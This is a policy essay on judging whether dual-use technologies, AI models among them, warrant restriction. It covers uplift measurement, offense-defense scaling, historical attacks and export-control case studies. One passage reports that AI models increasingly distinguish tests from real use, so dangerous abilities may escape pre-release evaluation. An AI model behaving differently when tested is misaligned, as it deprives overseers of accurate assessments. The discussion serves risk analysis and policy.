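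The effect of helping with one stage is also limited. If half of attackers already get through production, a perfect production tool can at most double the number of attacks. But a tool may also change other terms in the formula. People who expect to fail often don't try, so easier production could increase the number of attempts. In the second row of the table, twice as many attempts would mean 400 deaths.

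### The argument from small numbers

Very few people want to commit mass murder, but the chance of an attack still grows with the number of people who could carry one out. In the standard calculation, if each of N people independently has a chance p of carrying out an attack, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N.

Suppose p, the chance that a person with the means to attack does so in a given year, is one in a million. If 10,000 people have the means, the chance of a year without an attack is 99 per cent. With a million people it is 37 per cent, and with ten million it is about one in 22,000. If vetting those ten million people cut p to one in a hundred million, the chance of a year without an attack would rise to 90 per cent.

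The formula assumes people act independently, but attackers copy one another, so one attack can raise p for everybody else. It also leaves out how much damage an attack does. A near-certainty of at least one attack matters much more if that attack would kill a million people than if it would kill two.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) takes this argument furthest. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put them back, and asks what happens if one of them destroys the civilisation that draws it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He argues that states currently cannot reliably stop individuals before they act or reliably solve global coordination problems. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would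 cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves, and the danger depends on how many of them are able to act.

A technology can be this dangerous even if it is hard to use. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and thinks most cities might survive it. He then imagines that the same team could use the year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. Civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough to end it. In the formula, D is now so large that even a small chance of success is intolerable.

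The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases makes for bad policy. His point about data weakens the claim that the danger is already rising steadily, but it is less of an objection to Bostrom, who worries about a single discovery that might be impossible to predict from past trends.

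### What past attackers managed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best test of what a determined private group can do. It had money, thousands of members, trained scientists and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. From 1990 it tried to make botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, and released what it had made in and around Tokyo. Investigators know of nobody who developed botulism or anthrax as a result. The anthrax it sprayed from a rooftop in 1993 was a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

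The cult never got a working biological weapon, but it did better with chemical ones. Its sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 its members released more on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital. The cult had managed to produce sarin, but that batch was impure and the method of release was crude. Otherwise, the toll could have been much higher.

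Scholars often attribute failures like these to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with the scientists who first built a poliovirus from scratch, which suggested that repeating the work would be difficult and slow even for virologists who knew the system. The paper also argues that "low tech" methods may appeal more to terrorists. In an attack that took little expertise, members of the Rajneesh movement put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984. About 750 people fell ill, and nobody died.

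Tacit knowledge can become less of a barrier over time. Jonathan Tucker, whose framework for ranking technologies appears above, expected companies to turn the tools of synthetic biology into kits that amateurs could use. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* disputes the related claim that the growth of amateur biology could put such tools in terrorists' hands, calling it a "myth". Both could be right about different periods, because a kit can replace know-how that its buyer would otherwise have to learn, but only after somebody has developed a reliable one.

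In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) gives a more general reason for doubt. He argues that a new pathogen can cause a global catastrophe only if it spreads well, and that how well it spreads depends mostly on the people and places it encounters. Its maker could not calculate this from the design and would have to test it. Montague thinks this testing is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. If so, only well-funded programmes could do it, and governments should look for those programmes instead of restricting everyone's access to biotechnology.

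Montague's figure is a judgement, and he says that empirical data are lacking. His argument also covers only new agents. He makes an exception for smallpox, which spread for centuries, though he thinks health services would know how to respond to it. His argument is therefore good evidence against the idea that an amateur could invent a global plague, but we can learn little from it about attacks that kill hundreds or thousands.

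It is harder to say why biological attacks have been so rare. Perhaps few people want to carry them out, or perhaps many do but can't. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, supports the second explanation and attributes the rarity to technological limits. The answer greatly affects how many more attacks a new tool could enable. Suppose there has been one successful attack per decade. That could result from ten attempts with a 10 per cent chance of success each, or from a thousand attempts with a 0.1 per cent chance each. If a tool raised the chance of success to 50 per cent, there would be 5 successful attacks per decade in the first case and 500 in the second.

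Counting failed plots would help settle the matter, but many failures leave no trace. The known cases show at least that some people have the intent. Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks they would probably have used them. Some would-be attackers would turn to another method if they could not get the one they wanted, as Aum did. For those people, the harm a tool adds is the harm they do with it minus the harm they would have done without it.

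Average damage is no easier to estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses earlier findings that, in biological and chemical terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Extending this pattern, it estimates that about 14 in a million attacks would kill more than five billion people. If the pattern holds, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest attacks, because the tenfold rise in deaths outweighs the threefold fall in likelihood. Nobody has observed such an attack, and the paper calls its extrapolation "naive". It also cites Aum's attacks as causing more than 1,000 casualties, but that figure includes the injured, whereas the extrapolation is about deaths.

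### Compared with what

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to that already posed by other tools and knowledge. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out steps for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Under their framework, an analyst specifies the threat, then describes the risk and defences that exist without such models. The analyst next presents evidence of how much risk the models add, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

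If an AI model gives someone instructions that are already in a library book, the instructions may be dangerous, but restricting the model won't make them unavailable. The model may still add something by answering questions and correcting mistakes, even if every fact it uses is public, because someone who has the book may not be able to use it without help.

The choice of baseline can also hide a large change. Suppose a company releases five models, each raising attackers' chance of success by 60 per cent over the one before. Each increase may seem tolerable, but together they raise the chance more than tenfold, as much as the tool in the worked example. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor may never find reason to object.

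OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, avoids this by using a fixed date. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and guards against. To be on the main list, a capability has to meet five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
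- severe: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new: people could not do the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

In that version, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improving AI were on the main list. Nuclear and radiological weapons were on a second list, for areas that needed more research or did not yet meet the criteria.

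"Net new" is a marginal-risk test with a 2021 baseline, so later models cannot become the standard of comparison. But the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, which partly restores the moving baseline. The last criterion, which concerns recovery, covers part of the question about defenders that the government tests above leave out. The requirement that a capability be measurable is more troubling, because a serious danger may be hard to test for.

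These frameworks are rules that companies set for their own products. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated them in 2025. They note that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices compulsory.

### Measuring uplift

Researchers have four main ways to find out how much an AI model would help an attacker.

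| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed set of questions or tasks for the model | Whether the model has the relevant knowledge or skill; how this changes between models | Whether a person could turn the answers into an attack |
| Expert red team: specialists try to get dangerous help from the model | Whether the help is accurate, and what a skilled user could extract | What a beginner would think to ask, or how often anyone would succeed |
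| Randomised trial: some people get the model, others only ordinary tools | How much the model improves people's performance on the task | Performance on stages outside the trial, or by people unlike the participants |
| Observed attacks: reports of real misuse | That somebody had the intent, and how the whole chain worked in practice | What the attacker would have done without the model; attacks that nobody noticed |

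The most common error is to leave out the baseline. A high benchmark score shows that a model can give correct answers, but uplift depends on what its user could have found out without it. Even researchers who include a comparison can choose an unfair one. *Towards Risk Analysis* describes a machine-learning method that did nearly 29 times better than a conventional one on a biological engineering task. Its developers had spent more than a year on it, and nobody checked what further rounds of conventional work might have achieved in that time. The version of the method that did best on this task did worst on a very similar one.

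A second error is weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out everything a model can do. A tester who gives up after one refusal, or does not let the model use a search engine, will underestimate the help available to a patient attacker. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could also go unnoticed before release.

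Researchers also sometimes use novices in place of experts, because students are easier to recruit than experienced virologists or professional hackers, but the results may not apply to experts. Suppose a tool raises a student's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and a trained scientist's from 20 to 30 per cent. The student's chance rises tenfold and the scientist's by half. The increase in percentage points matters more here than the ratio, because if 100 students and 10 scientists make an attempt, the tool adds 0.9 expected successful attacks by students and one by scientists.

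Randomised trials provide the best baseline because they include a group without the model. OpenAI ran one with GPT-4 in January 2024, using 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On written tasks about creating a biological threat, access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. With so few participants, either difference could have been due to chance. The result does not show that the uplift was zero, and today's models are far more capable. Written answers also reveal little about practical skill, so a 2026 trial had novices do the work in a laboratory.

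Trials are poor at detecting rare successes. If a tool raises the chance of completing an attack from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and 100 people try with its help, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them succeeds. Researchers therefore test single stages, where successes are common enough to count, and have to estimate how the stages combine. They then face the problem in the worked example, where the same improvement in production could mean 180 extra deaths or 18.

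Evidence from real attacks avoids some of these problems, but it usually has no comparison group. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. The uplift might still be small if the same people would have managed with older tools. For the worst biological attacks, such evidence would come only after a disaster. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without proof of uplift, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

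## Testing whether defenders can keep up

A tool that greatly helps attackers may still be safe to sell freely if defenders can cancel the gain. Premise 2 of the argument for restriction is that defenders cannot do so in time. None of the official tests for control lists covers this, but Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, co-wrote two papers that supply most of a method for testing it. His paper with Ben Garfinkel is about what happens when attackers and defenders grow stronger together, and his paper with Toby Shevlane is about how much each side gains from a new piece of knowledge.

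### When both sides get stronger

A tool that helps attackers and defenders equally can often still change the balance between them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains why. Suppose a country walls off half of its border. The wall is nearly useless, because an invader can go round the end. If the country doubles its spending and walls off the other half, the wall becomes far more than twice as effective, and an invader who has also doubled its army may be worse off than before. The paper's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend them along the border with Belgium, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

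They also modelled the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that the program's makers and users don't know about. A program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them, defenders find D and repair them, and both search at random. The chance that the defenders missed any given flaw is (N − D)/N, so the attackers can expect to end up with

usable flaws = A × (N − D)/N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find 10, the attackers have 9 they can use. If a new tool lets each side find 50, the attackers have 25. If a better tool lets each side find 90, the attackers are back to 9, and if both sides find all 100, the attackers have none. So better tools for everyone help the attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help the defenders after that.

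Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. It also appears in their model of a ground invasion. The attacker masses troops at a few points, while the defender spreads troops along the whole front because it doesn't know where the attack will come. As the armies grow, breakthroughs at first get larger. They shrink once the defender has about as many soldiers at every point as can usefully fight there.

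Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern:

- A full defence at any one point works at that point.
- With enough investment, defenders can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, attackers can get well ahead of defenders at one or more points.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 90 per cent chance of hitting it. On average, one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred. To reverse this trend, the ship would have to fill the air around it with so many interceptors that nothing could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They are less sure about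 drone swarms, where full coverage is more plausible, leaving aside cost, because defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

The model of software flaws makes some strong assumptions. One is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better, because they repair what the attackers would have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might increase this overlap, which leaves the short-run effect of automation unclear. Another is that nobody adds new flaws. If defenders repair 100 a month and developers introduce 120, the defenders never catch up.

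A regulator also needs to know how close defenders are to finding all the flaws in a large program, but nobody knows how many it contains. The total can be estimated from how often separate searchers find the same flaws. If two teams working independently each find 50 flaws and only 5 are on both lists, each team has found about a tenth of the total, which must be around 500. With so many left to find, better tools for everyone would help attackers. If 45 are on both lists, the total is only about 56 and the search is nearly over. A 2017 RAND study suggested that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, though Garfinkel and Dafoe, who cite it, do not consider it conclusive. The estimate is less reliable when both teams use similar AI models, because they may find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

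The most doubtful simplification is that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. A patch does not protect users who haven't installed it, as the WannaCry attack showed, and publishing the patch can help attackers find the flaw.

### From knowledge to a working defence

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Some critics replied with an argument from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and later publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether that practice suits AI research. They identified factors that determine whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more, and most of these apply equally to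 releasing or restricting a technology.

How much attackers gain from a disclosure depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers anyway, whether they can understand it, and what else they need to use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. An intelligence agency may be too capable to gain much, and a bored teenager may not be capable enough. But if somebody releases a finished program that carries out the attack, the teenager gains as well.

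Like attackers, defenders may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it would be to spread.

A software patch, meaning a repair to a program, does well on the last two points. Programmers can often write one within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and the maker can send it to users' machines over the internet. If the flaw is in a website, the owner can protect every visitor with one change. A vaccine is much harder to develop and deliver. Scientists may not find one, as with HIV. If they do, they have to test it on volunteers, factories have to produce enough doses, and people have to turn up and accept the injection. Knowing how someone could make a virus more dangerous may help scientists find a vaccine, but it doesn't help with testing it,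 producing it or getting people vaccinated.

Defenders' ability to keep up also varies outside computing and biology. In 2003 a computer scientist published a way to work out the master key for a whole building from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-keyed system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the normal practice of his own field, where repairs are cheap. In a more extreme case, giving two rival countries the design of a uranium centrifuge would help each destroy the other's cities without helping either build bunkers.

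Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI often resembles the master key more than the software flaw, because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's trust in voices they recognise, which no software patch can fix. A detector might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls and deal with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They leave out the other benefits of openness, which bear on premise 4.

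### Two worked examples

The figures in these examples are invented. They show how coverage and delay can make a tool help one side more, even when everyone has equal access to it.

In the first example, a hospital group has 200 computer systems connected to the internet. On a given day each has a 1 per cent chance of an open flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open is

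1 − (0.99)^200 = 87 per cent

If the group halves the risk on every system, the overall chance falls only to 63 per cent. If it cuts the risk to a tenth, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent. To get below 5 per cent, it would have to reduce the risk on each system to about one in 3,900. Early improvements therefore reduce the overall chance proportionally less than they reduce the risk on each system.

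The attacker's chance of finding a way in depends heavily on whether the systems' flaws are independent. If all 200 systems run the same program and share its flaws, either all are open or none is. The chance of a way in is then only 1 per cent, but if there is one, the attacker can enter every system at once. Layered barriers also help. When the systems' flaws are independent, adding a second, independent check that stops nine intruders in ten cuts the chance of a successful break-in from 87 to 18 per cent.

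In the second example, an organisation's exposure to a flaw is the number of days between attackers producing a working exploit and the organisation installing the repair. If the repair comes first, exposure is zero. Suppose that, once the flaw becomes known, attackers need 30 days to produce an exploit without AI and 2 days with it, while the software's maker needs 15 days to write a repair without AI and 1 day with it. A typical hospital then takes 30 days to install the repair, or 7 if AI also helps with testing and installation.

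| Time to a repaired system | Exposure if attackers lack AI (30 days to exploit) | Exposure if attackers have AI (2 days to exploit) |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders without AI: 45 days | 15 days | 43 days |
| AI writes the repair: 31 days | 1 day | 29 days |
| AI writes the repair and helps install it: 8 days | 0 days | 6 days |

When both sides have AI but defenders use it only to write repairs, exposure nearly doubles, from 15 days to 29, because AI saves attackers 28 days and defenders only 14. A regulator who could keep AI from everybody would return exposure to 15 days. But if AI also speeds up installation of the repairs, unrestricted access reduces exposure to 6 days, and the same restriction would make hospitals less safe. In either case, a restriction that kept AI only from attackers would, if it worked, be the best option.

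The table also shows why attackers may gain first. Once they need only two days, further progress can save them no more than those two days, while most defenders can still save weeks. But the subtraction understates exposure when attackers discover a flaw before its maker does, because they can start using it before anyone starts to repair it.

Defenders need to stop only enough attacks to make attacking unprofitable. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), this happens when the chance of blocking an attack on a defended target exceeds 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of the attack and b is the gain from a success. If an extortion attempt costs £1,000 and a success yields £10,000, defenders have to block more than 90 per cent of attempts. If AI cuts the cost to £100, they have to block more than 99 per cent. So if attacks become ten times cheaper,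 the share that defenders can let through also falls to a tenth. The rule helps less against people who want to cause destruction, because they may value success so highly that no realistic defence would deter them.

### Where the experts disagree

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

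Hendrycks and colleagues say that developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a new pathogen, which multiplies in the meantime. Infrastructure has a problem called "patch lag", in which systems go unrepaired for years or even decades. Operators may be unable to interrupt the service, the company that wrote the software may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with Google's Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates and can be more resilient. They conclude that dual-use technology should spread widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

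This rule is clear, but it is hard to apply to a tool that searches for flaws in any software. Such a tool may favour defenders when used on Chrome and attackers when used on a waterworks, but a regulator usually has to make one decision about its release. The rule also leaves out technologies that favour attackers without threatening a catastrophe. Patch lag is a better reason to protect old systems than to restrict new tools for a short time. A two-year delay helps a pumping station that cannot update its software for twenty years only if the operator uses the time to disconnect the pumps from the internet or install manual controls.

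Lohn studied only computer security and collected nine common arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Arguments in the same row of the table are not paired with each other.

| Advantages for defenders | Advantages for attackers |
|---|---|
| They design the systems and networks | They need only one success |
| They can limit the damage, for example with backups | They choose whom to attack |
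| They can watch their own networks | They choose when to attack |
| They can use as much computing power as they can afford | They choose the goal |
| Attackers have to get past every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers and share information | Defenders have to keep their systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation and escalation | Many systems repeat the same weakness |
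| Most attacks are illegal | Many systems rely on one component |

Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others. A small firm that cannot pay people to watch its network all night could have AI do it. Defenders can run a large model on their own machines, but an intruder who tried to run one there, or sent large amounts of data elsewhere for analysis, might be noticed. If expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations might become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to protect.

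Rapid progress favours whoever can adopt new tools without waiting for approval, usually the attacker. Programmers who all rely on the same AI model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of products. Defenders also have to be careful with updates, since a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Lohn thinks AI could speed up the installation of updates where the only obstacle is overworked staff. AI would need to be about as good as an expert to help where the difficulty is predicting what an update will break.

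He found no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence in computer security, and did not try to weigh the arguments. According to CSET's summary of his study, defenders could gain the advantage, but AI would have to perform their tasks reliably, and they would have to keep up with faster discovery of flaws and use their power to slow intruders down. CSET calls this outcome "far from guaranteed".

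In her brief for International Security, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) attributes most failures of cyber defence to poor management, and the success of attackers to their simpler goals. Attack and defence need similar skills, and defenders have full access to their own systems, so a well-run organisation can remove much of the attacker's apparent advantage.

The examples of Chrome and the waterworks support Slayton's argument. Both face the same flaw-finding tool, but the organisations responsible for them differ in how quickly they can make repairs. A regulator still can't rely on better management, because in a country with thousands of badly run water companies, most will still be badly run next year. Although Slayton is right about why these companies are vulnerable, Hendrycks and colleagues may still be right that they will stay vulnerable long enough to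 matter.

They disagree more directly about physical sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could help a novice damage a power grid, for instance by switching many digital thermostats on and off until the surges burn out transformers. Slayton argues that causing physical effects is much harder than breaking in, because it depends on tacit knowledge of the plant. AI may weaken this barrier. Lohn notes that it could give attackers rare knowledge of specialised industrial systems, while the plant's own staff would learn less from it. But AI could not easily supply facts that nobody has recorded. So Slayton's objection is strongest for precise, hidden sabotage like Stuxnet, and weaker for an attacker who just wants to turn something off.

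Lohn's list and Slayton's argument both concern computers, so neither does much to show whether defenders can keep up in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. The report also says that how to steer the balance towards safety is largely an open question.

### A checklist for regulators

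A regulator could test premise 2 by answering these questions in writing:

1. **Who is attacking whom, and for what purpose?** Name a type of attacker, a type of target and a harm.
2. **Which attackers would gain?** Look for people who could use the technology but could not otherwise get the same capability.
3. **Does an effective defence exist?** If not, estimate how long it would take to find one, and whether access to the technology would help the people looking.
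4. **Who has to act for the defence to work?** It might be one company, every hospital or every household.
5. **How long is the defence lag?** Compare the time attackers need with the time until, say, nine in ten potential victims have the defence in place.
6. **Who would still be exposed after that?** Consider whether they could protect themselves in another way, such as by disconnecting equipment.
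7. **Are defenders approaching full coverage?** Check whether they are closing openings faster than new ones appear.
8. **Do defenders need the technology themselves, and could they lose it?** *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that access to the most advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that suppliers can revoke it.

If no effective defence exists, premise 2 is true until somebody finds one. If a defence exists but will take two years to reach most victims, the premise is true for about two years. As with the lock testers, a restriction that also binds defenders may lengthen that delay.

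### Signs of a badly done test

Some assessors stop measuring the defence lag when a repair is released. In the hospital example, they would record a lag of 15 days instead of the actual 45. Others count only the most capable attackers. Foreign intelligence services may already have a capability, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. An assessment has to include them too.

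Another warning sign is a statistic that measures something other than the balance between attack and defence. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* criticises the use of conflict death rates as evidence that this balance is stable. Deaths also depend on how often people fight and whom they choose to attack.

The most serious mistake is to count only well-resourced defenders. Corsi and colleagues note that people with poor internet access or little technical knowledge may be unable to use AI to defend themselves, and *Sovereign by necessity?* extends the worry about badly equipped organisations to whole countries. Averages can hide this problem. Suppose a country has 200 water companies. Half are well run, with a 0.1 per cent chance of an open flaw on a given day, and half are badly run, with a 1.9 per cent chance. The average is 1 per cent, and the chance that at least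 one company has an open flaw is 87 per cent. If the well-run companies buy an AI tool that removes all their flaws, that chance falls only to 85 per cent.

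## Testing whether a restriction would hold and what it costs

Premise 3 is that the restriction would keep the technology from attackers, and premise 4 is that the harm it prevents would outweigh its drawbacks.

A restriction only has to hold until most defenders have a countermeasure. A rule that keeps the technology from attackers for six months is enough if most hospitals will have a countermeasure by then, but if they need five years, it leaves them exposed for four and a half.

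### Ways round a restriction

Officials who apply the written criteria on foreign availability can overestimate or underestimate it. A product in a foreign catalogue may be worse than the restricted one, or its maker may refuse to sell to buyers it doesn't know. But a product that no foreign company makes today may appear next year because the restriction has left customers looking for one.

AI models show how quickly customers can turn to foreign suppliers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (2026) compares leading American models with Chinese ones that anyone can download and run anywhere. Developers or the US government can cut off access to the American models, as happened for about three weeks in June 2026. By mid-2026, Chinese models were handling about 61 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many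 companies' models. OpenRouter may not be typical, and much of the Chinese models' appeal is their price. Foreign supply could also be restricted. Thorbecke reports in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that China has proposed export controls on its own models.

Copying is hard to prevent when the product is information, because someone who obtains a program can give it to a million people, whereas someone who steals a missile has only one. Developers can also copy an AI model indirectly by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation, though the copy may be a poor one. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

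Theft can defeat a restriction even when very few organisations have the technology. The exploit behind the WannaCry attack came from the US National Security Agency, which had meant to keep it secret.

Other people may also make the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of encryption that lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ did not publish it. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who knew nothing of his work, announced an equivalent method in 1977. Secrecy had kept the method from the public for about four years, and GCHQ could not have predicted how long it would do so.

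To block these routes, a regulator needs a point of control that attackers have to pass through and officials can watch. Few factories make shoulder-fired missiles, so export licences affect almost everyone who wants a new one. Officials also have to enforce the restriction. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the Trump administration is not enforcing the export controls on AI models that it inherited from the Biden administration.

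### Strong encryption, 1996–2000

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. An American company could sell any encryption at home, but needed a licence from the State Department to export it, and could get quick approval only for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to find as a 40-bit one. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the police feared losing the ability to overhear criminals and terrorists.

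Netscape, which made the leading web browser, published a version with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations. By January 1997 a student at Berkeley needed only three and a half hours to find a 40-bit key.

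Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading abroad without licences. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared on computers overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a computer.

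The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, used a machine that cost it less than 250,000 dollars to find a 56-bit key in under three days. The following year researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

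A limit on key length is very clear and easy to measure. But unlike the European limit on hydrogen peroxide, it could not separate harmful users from harmless ones, because bank customers need encryption as strong as criminals do. The limit also stayed the same for years while computers got faster.

Supporters of the controls reasonably replied that most people use whatever comes with their software. A rule that kept strong encryption out of ordinary products could leave many careless criminals' messages readable, even if careful criminals had PGP. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much that helped. It is clearer that American companies lost foreign sales and foreign customers got weak protection. Some of the harm came much later and affected Americans too. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade keys, and that an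 attacker could trick them into using one.

### Intrusion software, 2013–2017

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of tools for "intrusion software". They worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. In one case, researchers had found FinFisher, a spying program from a British-German company, in emails sent to Bahraini activists.

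To meet the definition, intrusion software had to be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carried out somebody else's instructions. The members controlled the systems for generating, operating and delivering such software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself off the list so that people would not need a licence to take an infected phone abroad.

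Many working exploits fit that definition. Security researchers write them to prove to a software company that a flaw is real, and testers use programs that generate and deliver them to check whether a client's network is safe. So a researcher in one country who explained an exploit to a company in another might be exporting controlled technology. An engineer who discussed it with a foreign colleague in the same office might be too, because American rules can treat that conversation as an export.

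The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how Japan's version of the control applied. Researchers at the contest win prizes for breaking into phones, and the manufacturers learn about the flaws. The American government dropped its draft and went back to the other members to renegotiate.

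In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents from their controls on intrusion software. They also narrowed the rule on operating intrusion software to cover only its command and control, and exempted tools that install authorised updates. The United States put its own version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed to the controls.

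The drafters had described the software by what it does, but spyware companies and security testers use much the same functions. Only the testers have the consent of the device's owner. The 2017 exemptions depend partly on purpose, which is harder for officials to check than function and which a dishonest exporter can lie about. The members accepted that weakness because the earlier wording could have stopped people from repairing software flaws.

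The control also burdened researchers more than spyware companies. A spyware company has a few large government contracts and can pay a lawyer to apply for each licence, while a researcher may need to tell dozens of companies about a flaw within days. Hacking Team, the kind of company campaigners wanted to stop, obtained a general export licence from the Italian government, which did not withdraw it until 2016. However, much of the alarm was about an American draft that never took effect, so nobody can count the flaws that went unreported because of the control.

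### Where control over AI models is still possible

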